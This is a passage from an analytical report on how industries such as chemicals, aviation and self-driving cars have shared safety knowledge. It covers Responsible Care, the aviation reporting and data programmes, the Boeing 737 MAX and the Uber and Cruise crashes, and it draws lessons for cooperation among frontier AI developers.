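After the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a national commission recommended that oil drillers copy Responsible Care, though nobody had yet tested whether the programme prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was the first study to do so, using data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

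The economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members' plants. The higher rate may mean that the programme failed here too, or it may only reflect that firms with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

To separate the two effects, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a legal requirement that firms cut hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to make these cuts anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment used to make the cuts captures or burns gases before they leave the plant and does nothing to prevent falls or explosions, so the requirement should not have affected accidents directly. From this they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3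 percent.

That figure is probably too high. It implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. The estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This is easier to believe, and they estimated that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

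Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied both pollution and accidents, in the same industry over the same years and with similar methods. A difference in the data is therefore unlikely to explain why the programme apparently reduced accidents but not pollution. They argue that preventing accidents was profitable, while reducing pollution often was not.

A firm with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and faces fewer claims for damages. It can prevent some accidents cheaply by getting managers to pay attention and correct mistakes, and workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Responsible Care was well suited to this kind of prevention because it made chief executives sign a report every year and answer to their peers, and it made plants audit their own safety. But cutting pollution usually required new equipment or a redesigned process, and several of the chemicals in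 the register were unregulated, so a firm might spend a great deal and get nothing back.

This resembles the nuclear industry, where INPO's advice on preventing shutdowns saved utilities money. The chemical makers' association held many workshops where firms exchanged methods, and firms do not need an inspector to make them use methods that lower their own costs. Shared safety research is likely to spread easily when it also lowers costs, but knowing how to take a precaution is not enough when it costs a firm more than it saves.

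### Protecting the reputation without changing the conduct

Members of Responsible Care could protect the industry's reputation by behaving better or by persuading people to worry less. King and Lenox compare them with fishermen, who have to catch fewer fish to save their stocks because publicity can't replenish them. A chemical association can try to save its industry's reputation by working on public opinion without reducing pollution.

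Barnett and King think something like this explains their results. When people already know what a plant does and what could go wrong, they learn little new from an accident there and are less inclined to suspect every other plant. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still expected accidents. The association also helped the firm involved respond quickly after an accident. Barnett and King did not measure this communication directly, so their explanation remains a plausible interpretation. But their figures measure the harm done by each accident, which a fall in the number of accidents would not by itself reduce.

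Michael Givel, in a study cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. His conclusion is too harsh if the accident results are even roughly right. Openness also has some value to people who live near a plant, whatever the company's motives.

Still, the programme's success with the public may have weakened the case for helping rivals, because a shared reputation encourages firms to cooperate on safety only while the public holds them responsible for one another's failures. In the earlier illustration, firm A gained by sharing its safety technique only if a failure at firm B would cost A more than 5 percent of B's loss. A joint publicity campaign could push A's loss below that level without making B's product any safer.

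### Outside certification

The programme's lack of checks drew criticism early. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report, described the programme's collective action problems. King and Lenox later concluded that it needed penalties administered by "informed outsiders". A trade association has legal and practical reasons to go easy on its members, so the penalties had to come from outside, from people able to find out what a firm was really doing. King and Lenox noted that their own study was possible only because American plants had to publish their emissions.

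Barnett and King report that the association's leadership of the programme changed, partly because of research suggesting that members had not cut their pollution, and that it reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour. In 2002, responding to Lenox's work, the association told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the decisive change to 2005, when independent certification became compulsory for every participant. Programmes in other countries vary a great deal, and *Voluntary Codes* notes that many national associations do not require their members to take part.

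In principle, certification addresses both kinds of free riding by members. A firm can no longer claim to follow the rules while ignoring them, and a careless firm has less reason to join if an auditor is likely to expose it. Certification could also reduce free riding by firms that stay out. Once people outside the industry can trust the certificate, they can favour certified firms, so more of the benefit goes to the firms that pay for it. Each firm's reputation would then depend less on the others', because the public could tell some of them apart.

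It is hard to tell how much certification has improved conduct. The main studies of pollution and accidents stop in 2001, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning covers only programmes without outside certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report as saying that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise, but he has an interest in that claim. Certification also came soon after the new management system and the security programme, so their effects are hard to separate. In addition, firms that disliked the audits could leave, which would make the remaining members look better even if none had improved.

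What the auditors certify also matters. An auditor of a management system can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste and that its staff follow it, without establishing that the company produces less waste.

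## Airlines and aircraft makers

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw plenty of precedent for this and cited the airline industry.

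Aviation resembles AI more closely than nuclear power does in one respect, because its companies really compete. American airlines have set their own fares and routes since deregulation began in 1978, and Boeing and Airbus compete for almost every large order for airliners. Flying is also very safe. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, notes that American airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, also presents the airlines as an example for AI companies to follow.

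But airlines rarely share their safety data directly with one another. They give it to a neutral organisation, under rules worked out with a regulator that can ground them. Bauranov describes a system in which one operator's failure leads to compulsory changes for all the others. The government therefore has a large role in Lehane's precedent.

### Confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a similar misunderstanding had led a crew from another airline to narrowly miss the same mountain, but their company had warned only its own pilots. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide for pilots, traces the American system of confidential reporting to a crash that year that exposed this lack of sharing between airlines.

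The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, began a reporting programme in April 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to another organisation, and that August NASA, the space agency, agreed to handle the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else may report a hazard or a mistake to NASA, including their own. The reporter's name is on a strip of the form. NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, but then they send it back and keep no copy. They also remove other details that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA (2021), details that could identify companies. NASA publishes its findings for the public, the industry and the FAA. The FAA promises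 not to ask for the original reports or use them to punish anybody, and it says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidence.

Filing a report also protects the person who files it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the person responsible or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent, they reported it to NASA within ten days, and they had a clean record for five years. Pilots often file reports for this reason, according to AOPA, so the system relies on self-interest as well as public spirit.

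This protection has limits, since NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. NASA also cannot make anyone fix a problem. Only the FAA can issue an order in response to a report. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way of learning, not a tool for whistleblowing or enforcement. But an airline cannot easily suppress an embarrassing incident, because any crew member can report it directly to NASA.

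### Pooled flight data

Airlines and aircraft makers cooperate through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry set up in 1997. Its members include Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions. They decide by consensus which precautions would save the most lives, and each company carries them out voluntarily.

At first CAST worked mainly from past accidents. Since 2007 it has also had access to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that collects the data aircraft record on ordinary flights. Airlines add their employees' safety reports, and the FAA adds radar data. FAA (2020) counts 31 million flight records from airlines, up from fewer than one million when the programme began.

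The airlines would not contribute sensitive data until they had agreed on how to protect it. They chose MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to hold the data and remove anything that would identify a particular flight, crew or airline. An airline can compare its own flights with the industry average but cannot look up a competitor's data. The FAA has promised not to use the data for punishment, and a board of officials and industry representatives decides which studies to authorise.

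One of these studies examined a device that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Reports showed it sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were beginning to distrust it. ASIAS analysts worked out what caused the false alarms, and CAST adopted two measures to reduce them. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), pilots reported fewer false alarms afterwards. A single airline would have found it harder to tell whether the alarms came from a fault in the device or from something unusual about its own routes.

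The programme also discourages free riding. According to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, participants get exclusive access to some of the programme's analyses, so the pooled data is a club good that companies gain access to by contributing. The NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing*, written for operators of business aircraft, advertises the chance to learn from other contributors. But when 45 airlines had joined, only 15 business aviation operators had, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that some operators feared misuse of their data or doubted that they would benefit much.

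Like INPO, CAST is a voluntary arrangement backed by a regulator. It cannot force an airline to follow its advice, but the FAA can put pressure on airlines that ignore it. Since 2018 every scheduled American airline has needed an approved system for finding and reducing its own risks. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the dangers that CAST and ASIAS identify, and they can watch it more closely if it hasn't. The FAA can also revoke an airline's right to operate if it won't comply with the law.

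Secrecy persuades companies to contribute information, but it can also keep that information from people who could act on it. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021) found that the FAA was not giving its own inspectors information from ASIAS about national trends that could have improved their oversight. Even an inspector who knew an airline well might not have known that its problem was part of a national trend.

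### How much sharing improved safety

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. This is more plausible than the claim in SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, which credits the drop to CAST's measures.

These causes are hard to separate. The ground-warning device helped to eliminate one of the most common kinds of fatal crash, but the FAA had required airlines to install it by 2005. The improvement was nearly complete when ASIAS started, so ASIAS can explain little of it. The airlines that contribute to ASIAS also fly about 99 percent of American airline operations, which leaves almost no other airlines to compare them with. The study of false alarms is better evidence that sharing helps, because the benefit followed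 from a particular discovery, but it shows only that pilots had fewer distractions, not that fewer people died.

A collision in January 2025 showed that good data does little if nobody acts on it. An army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators counted 15,214 earlier cases of aircraft coming close to each other, 85 of them serious. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said of the FAA that "the data was in their own systems," according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

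The FAA had reviewed the near-collisions one at a time and missed the pattern. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the agency had also ignored warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* describes testimony that controllers feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. An official promise not to punish people for reporting problems does little good if their own boss will punish them.

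FedScoop reports that the NTSB also partly blamed poor information sharing between the FAA and the Department of Defense, and that the army was unaware of some of the risks around the airport. Civilian airlines had spent decades building a system for learning from each other, but the army was also flying in their airspace.

### Who loses when an airliner crashes

If the argument from shared reputation holds for airlines, a crash at one should hurt the others. The evidence for this is less clear than in the nuclear and chemical industries. Havelaar, in a student thesis, reports that Chance and Ferris (1987) examined 49 crashes and found that the airline lost an average of 1.2 percent of its share value on the day of the crash, but found no effect on the industry as a whole.

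That average may hide gains at some airlines and losses at others. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two. They looked only at airlines that had not crashed, and measured how far each one competed in the same markets as the one that had. Then they estimated a relationship that amounts to

*abnormal return* = *α* + *β* × *overlap*

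The abnormal return is how far an airline's share price departs from its expected path. An airline with no overlap cannot win passengers from the one that crashed, so *α* measures how it is affected when people become less willing to fly. If *α* is negative, airlines share a loss. The other number, *β*, measures how much better an airline does the more directly it competes with the one that crashed, and a positive value means passengers are switching.

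Suppose, with invented figures, that *α* is −1 percent and *β* is 3 percent. An airline with no overlap would lose 1 percent of its value, one with an overlap of a third would see no change, and one with an overlap of two thirds would gain 1 percent. A study that averaged the three would find an effect of zero.

Bosch and colleagues found evidence that a crash frightens some passengers away from flying and sends others to competitors. The airline that competes most directly with the one that crashed therefore has the most to gain. This complicates the argument from shared reputation, because the closest rivals do similar work and so are often the firms whose help would be most useful, yet they have the weakest reason to give it.

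Investors also punish unsafe airlines to some extent through share prices. *Market forces and aircraft safety*, a university thesis, found that investors' reactions to accidents gave airlines and aircraft makers a reason to spend money on safety, even though passengers cannot judge the safety of something as complex as an aircraft. The results for individual airlines were mixed. Askell and colleagues worried that customers could not judge AI products either, but airliner crashes at least cannot be hidden, and public investigators usually explain what caused them.

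### Why airlines share anyway

If an airline can gain from a rival's crash, it most likely contributes to ASIAS because it gets other airlines' data in return. In the earlier illustration, firm A lost 3 by giving its safety technique to firm B, because B's customers would have switched to A after a failure. If B has an equally useful technique of its own and the two firms swap, A still loses 3 by making B safer, but it gains 20 from the reduction in its own risk. Both firms come out 17 ahead, even if neither cares about the other's reputation.

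A swap also avoids much of the difficulty of selling a safety technique that the buyer cannot judge in advance. An airline doesn't have to price each lesson. It contributes its records and receives any lessons found in the pooled records, including warnings about dangers it had never thought to look for.

Sharing also carries little competitive risk for airlines. They compete on fares, routes and service, and a record of how steeply an aircraft descended into Denver reveals none of these, especially once MITRE has removed the airline's name. Because airlines buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, they have many of the same problems. Frontier AI developers have fewer problems in common because each builds its own models, and a detailed account of how a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it.

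Exchanging safety knowledge works best between firms that have about as much to teach as to learn. A company far ahead of its rivals in safety would get less back, and might keep its methods to itself unless it also feared for the industry's reputation. Firms can therefore cooperate without a shared reputation, but whether they do then depends on what each has to offer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, like AI developers, compete over the design of their products, and the case of the 737 MAX is much less encouraging. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737,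 a design from the 1960s.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing wanted to assure airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need expensive simulator training for the new model, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

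Boeing's membership in CAST was little help with the 737 MAX. CAST and ASIAS look for patterns in what happens to aircraft in service, but the MAX's fault was in a new design, and Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the details quiet. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Airbus was in no position to spot the mistake, and it had no reason to help Boeing finish an aircraft meant to win customers back from Airbus.

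The regulator, the FAA, did not make up for this. It had delegated much of the work of checking the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

Airliners became far safer over decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed hard, so competition does not always make aircraft more dangerous. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the company would have been much better off taking more care. But that penalty came too late to save the passengers. The managers who were trying to catch up with Airbus saw the cost of delay immediately, while the cost of a crash was uncertain and years away. Pressure to meet a deadline can therefore outweigh even strong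 incentives from liability and reputation.

Airbus didn't share Boeing's loss in any obvious way. It delivered 863 airliners in 2019, while Boeing delivered 380. Airbus could take over only some of Boeing's orders, because customers had already booked most of its production for years ahead. A software company might be able to take on a rival's customers more quickly, and so gain more from the rival's failure.

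Regulators around the world finally protected passengers by ordering the 737 MAX out of service within days of the second crash. The FAA, one of the last to act, kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Lehane partly recognises the need for such powers in his own proposals for AI. Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, six days before he cited the airlines as a precedent.

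## Autonomous vehicles

Among older industries, self-driving cars are probably the closest to frontier AI. Their developers compete over the design of a product, as Boeing and Airbus do, and each wants to bring it to market first. They also depend on machine learning, training much of their software on recorded driving instead of writing a rule for every situation. These companies have written a good deal about safety together, but they have shared very little of what they have learned from their own cars.

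### Joint documents and standards

Four joint efforts stand out.

| Effort | Who took part | What they shared | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019) | Eleven carmakers, suppliers and technology companies | Principles for design and testing | Nobody |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (from 2019) | Developers, carmakers and ride-hailing companies | Best-practice documents | Nobody |
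| UL 4600 (2020) | A panel of developers, suppliers, insurers, academics and officials | A list of what a safety argument must cover | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer |
| Mobileye's safety model (2017) and IEEE 2846 (2022) | Mobileye alone, then an industry working group | A formula, then a list of assumptions | Nobody |

None of them obliges a company to hand over test data, records of near misses or software.

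Eleven companies produced *Safety First for Automated Driving*: Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler's American arm, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. In the BMW press release *Automotive and mobility industry leaders publish first of its kind framework*, Ederer calls the document "non-binding" and the eleven the broadest representation across the industry. But the group did not include Waymo, Cruise, Uber or Tesla, some of the most active developers of driverless cars.

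Roads & Bridges' *Coalition that includes Audi, BMW, Intel, and Here releases white paper* (2019) reports the group's claim that its 157-page white paper offered "clear traceability", proving autonomous vehicles "safer than the average driver". The white paper describes a method for proving safety but does not prove that any particular car is safe, and the companies did not publish the test results a reader would need to judge theirs. According to ITS International, the companies intended the next version as a proposal for an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report based on the document in 2020, but technical reports give guidance and impose no requirements.

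Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in 2019 with SAE, an engineering standards body. AutoVision News (2023) lists ten core members: Aurora, Cruise, General Motors, Lyft, Motional, Torc Robotics, Uber, Volkswagen, Waymo and Zoox. Tesla is not on the list. SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024) says that the small membership lets the consortium agree faster than many standards committees, and the consortium's director confirms that following its documents is voluntary.

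The documents cover subjects such as training test drivers, dealing with police and firefighters, and collecting data. PAVE's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium* explains that members agree on why a topic matters and what to recommend, but leave each developer to decide how to do it, which is what a rival would most like to know. A document might recommend, for example, that a company monitor its test drivers for inattention, without disclosing how often any member's drivers had been inattentive or which kind of monitoring had worked.

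AVSC says its goal is to build public trust in automated vehicles. A 2024 AVSC document lists the safety topics that developers should explain to the public, and another, on test drivers, says that good practice can increase trust in the technology and in the companies that sell it. So the members apparently believe that they share a reputation. SAE Update (2023) reports over 10,000 downloads of AVSC documents from more than 30 countries, and Uhrinek (2024) reports that the federal regulator has asked AVSC to comment on the regulator's studies. But the download count doesn't show whether any company changed its practices.

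UL 4600 is a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation best known for testing electrical goods. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer that claims its car can cope with rain, for instance, must say how it knows this, what could make the claim false, and what it will measure on the road to find out if it was wrong. The standard also includes long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider, so a company can learn from problems others have had.

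UL 4600 goes further than the other three efforts by requiring an independent assessment, but the assessor may be an employee of the developer, provided that the assessor is separate from the engineers who built the car. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. The developer can keep both the safety case and the assessment secret, and American law doesn't require any company to use the standard.

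### A published formula

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017, shared something more precise. That year three of its researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, published a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns ordinary ideas of careful driving into rules that a computer can check. One rule says how far a car must stay behind another so that it can stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

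*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*𝒻² / 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*𝒻 is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate *a* until it does. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives the distance it then needs to stop, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

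Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. If the rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 while the front car brakes at 8, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If the developer assumes that its own car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. A smaller gap shortens the journey and gives other drivers less room to cut in, so a company has a commercial reason to choose optimistic numbers.

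Cars from two companies can follow the same safety formula and drive very differently if the companies make different assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE 2846, a standard that a working group led by Intel produced for the engineers' association IEEE, partly addresses this problem by listing the assumptions a safety model must consider. But it leaves the values to developers or regulators, and developers need not publish the ones they choose.

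The formula also assumes that the car knows the position and speed of everything around it. Mobileye did not share the software that works this out, which was its main product. It gave away its definition of safe behaviour and might benefit if everyone adopted it, because customers and regulators would then judge all cars by a test that Mobileye had designed. But when Nvidia announced a similar model in 2019, Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, publicly accused it of copying.

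### Why companies withhold their data

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) investigates why developers rarely share records of crashes and near misses. In 2023, the researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, about half in the traditional car industry and half in specialised autonomous driving work. Each interview lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The researchers drew themes from the answers rather than choosing them in advance.

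None of the interviewees used outside data on dangerous situations to design their vehicles, though they all saw the benefits of sharing. One thought it made little sense for so many companies to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area recording the same streets. They did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, since most already blurred faces in their recordings. Some of the reasons companies usually give for not sharing data may therefore be excuses.

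The main obstacle was that the data would reveal how a company worked. Interviewees described four things that a rival could infer from it:

- what the company counted as dangerous, which took a long time to learn
- how it had built its sensors and its machine learning systems
- where its cars were most likely to fail
- who might be legally responsible for an incident

One interviewee's company had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because this often meant a vehicle had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A rival that received the labelled recordings would also learn to do this. Labelling is also expensive, and another company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to annotate data. A third interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to sell it.

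A near-miss record gives a developer of self-driving cars both a safety lesson and material for improving the product, and it is hard to share one without the other. In aviation, by contrast, crews report mistakes confidentially and airlines pool flight records that reveal little about how they compete.

The interviewees acknowledged that no company led in every respect. In principle, this makes exchanging data attractive, as it does for airlines. But each company believed its own data gave it a unique advantage, and would be reluctant to exchange it for data it thought less valuable. The companies can't all be right about whose data is more valuable, but they can check only by looking at each other's data.

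Sandhaus and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts, so it may overrepresent people willing to talk about the subject. The interviews also covered only Western attitudes. The study reports why employees think their companies refuse to share, but it doesn't measure how much a company would lose by sharing.

To get around the problem, it suggests that companies could train a common model on each other's data without seeing the data, or let universities act as intermediaries. They could also contribute descriptions of dangerous situations to a shared simulator. A rival that reads a description of a cyclist emerging from behind a parked lorry learns what to test, but not how another company's car detects the cyclist. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI have run a scenario database of this kind, called Safety Pool, since 2021.

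Carmakers have shared a valuable safety invention before. Sandhaus and colleagues note that Volvo let competitors use its patented three-point seat belt for free. But rivals could copy the seat belt, a finished part, without learning how to build a better engine.

### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed while a person supervises. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that the agency served the order on 108 companies. NHTSA's acting head said the reports would help the agency find safety problems quickly and reassure the public that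 the government was watching, according to a news release quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*.

The order solves the free-rider problem for the information it covers. Every developer must contribute, and NHTSA publishes much of what it receives, so a company can read about its rivals' crashes. But the order leaves out near misses, which are more common and often just as instructive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account of a crash confidential. In 2025 Tesla did this with its accounts of crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

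The published crash totals are easy to misread. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. The reports also don't include how many miles each company's cars have driven, so a high crash count may only reflect a large fleet. Sandhaus and colleagues add that crash forms contain too little information about the vehicle's movements and surroundings to help engineers improve a design.

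NHTSA extended the requirement beyond its original end date of June 2024 but has since relaxed it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requires them to report some minor ones. NHTSA's chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the changes would let manufacturers develop faster and waste less time on process. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes them as part of a federal plan to speed up American development of autonomous vehicles. Competitive pressure can therefore affect regulators as well as companies.

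Even so, this order and California's permit system have had more force than the voluntary documents. NHTSA can fine a company for sending an incomplete report, as it did Cruise, while a company risks little by ignoring an AVSC recommendation.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided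 a collision in 17 of them.

Korosec (2018) reported the next day, in *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*, that Uber had stopped testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Arizona's governor then suspended its permission to test in the state, and Uber gave up its operations there. Uber settled with Herzberg's family before the end of March, according to *Uber Settles in Fatal Autonomous Crash* (Auto Rental News, 2018). Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

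The crash continued to damage Uber's reputation. *Uber Scalded for 'Outrageous Safety Lapses' in 2018 Pedestrian Death* (Ausick, 2019) describes new criticism from Consumer Reports after the board published its findings. Uber had resumed limited testing by then, but in December 2020 it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. Ronn Torossian, a public relations consultant, says that Uber received about 26 percent of Aurora's shares and invested $400 million in the company. He thinks the crash made Uber less willing to continue the project but was not enough to end it. Developing the cars was also very expensive and would not bring in much revenue for years, so Uber might have left the field anyway.

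The crash also set back some rivals, but not by much. Toyota paused its tests on American public roads, partly out of concern for its test drivers, and Nvidia suspended its own tests. Boston asked another developer, nuTonomy, to pause its tests briefly. A bill to let companies put many more driverless cars on the road failed in the U.S. Senate that year. The crash probably hurt its chances, though several senators had already objected to the bill.

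Other rivals tried to show that they were different. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept testing, and its chief executive said he was confident its cars could have handled the situation. Mobileye ran its software on the police video and announced that the software had detected Herzberg about a second before the impact. Two weeks after the crash, California went ahead with its plan to accept applications to test cars with nobody inside, and it gave Waymo the first such permit in October. In December Waymo launched a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, the metropolitan area where Herzberg had died.

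Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) suggest that the public did blame the whole technology for a while. The share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. The Tempe crash probably contributed to this increase, but five days after it, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system also crashed in California, killing its driver. Opinion can change sharply even without a famous accident. In the same survey, the share rose from 55 percent in early 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023.

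Share prices are less informative here than they were for chemicals or nuclear power. Uber was not yet a listed company, and Waymo was a small part of Alphabet. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent on the day its suspension of testing became known, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.9 percent. A simple event study would put the unexpected loss at nearly 5 percent, but one company's fall on a single day is weak evidence. Nvidia had also supplied technology to Uber, so investors may have worried about Nvidia's own liability or sales rather than the reputation of self-driving cars. Zacks' *Uber crash to delay self driving technology* identified five stocks at risk, but it was advice to investors and did not measure losses.

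The crash led competitors to cooperate on at least one subject. The AVSC's first best-practice document, published in November 2019, covered how to choose, train and supervise test drivers. The advice was useful after Tempe and revealed little about any company's technology. The safety board, rather than the companies, published the harder lesson, which concerned software that kept changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle.

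### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's dealings with the authorities made matters much worse. In meetings with officials the next day, its staff played a video of the accident but didn't point out the dragging, which some officials may not have seen because of poor internet connections. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

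On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

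These fines were tiny compared with the cost of losing permission to operate. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident was therefore not the only cause, but it had kept Cruise out of the market for most of a year while its main competitor grew.

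That competitor was Waymo. Two months before the accident, state regulators had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo kept its permits when Cruise lost its own. In early 2024, local objections delayed Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco by a few weeks, but officials approved it in March. By August, Waymo was providing 100,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in May.

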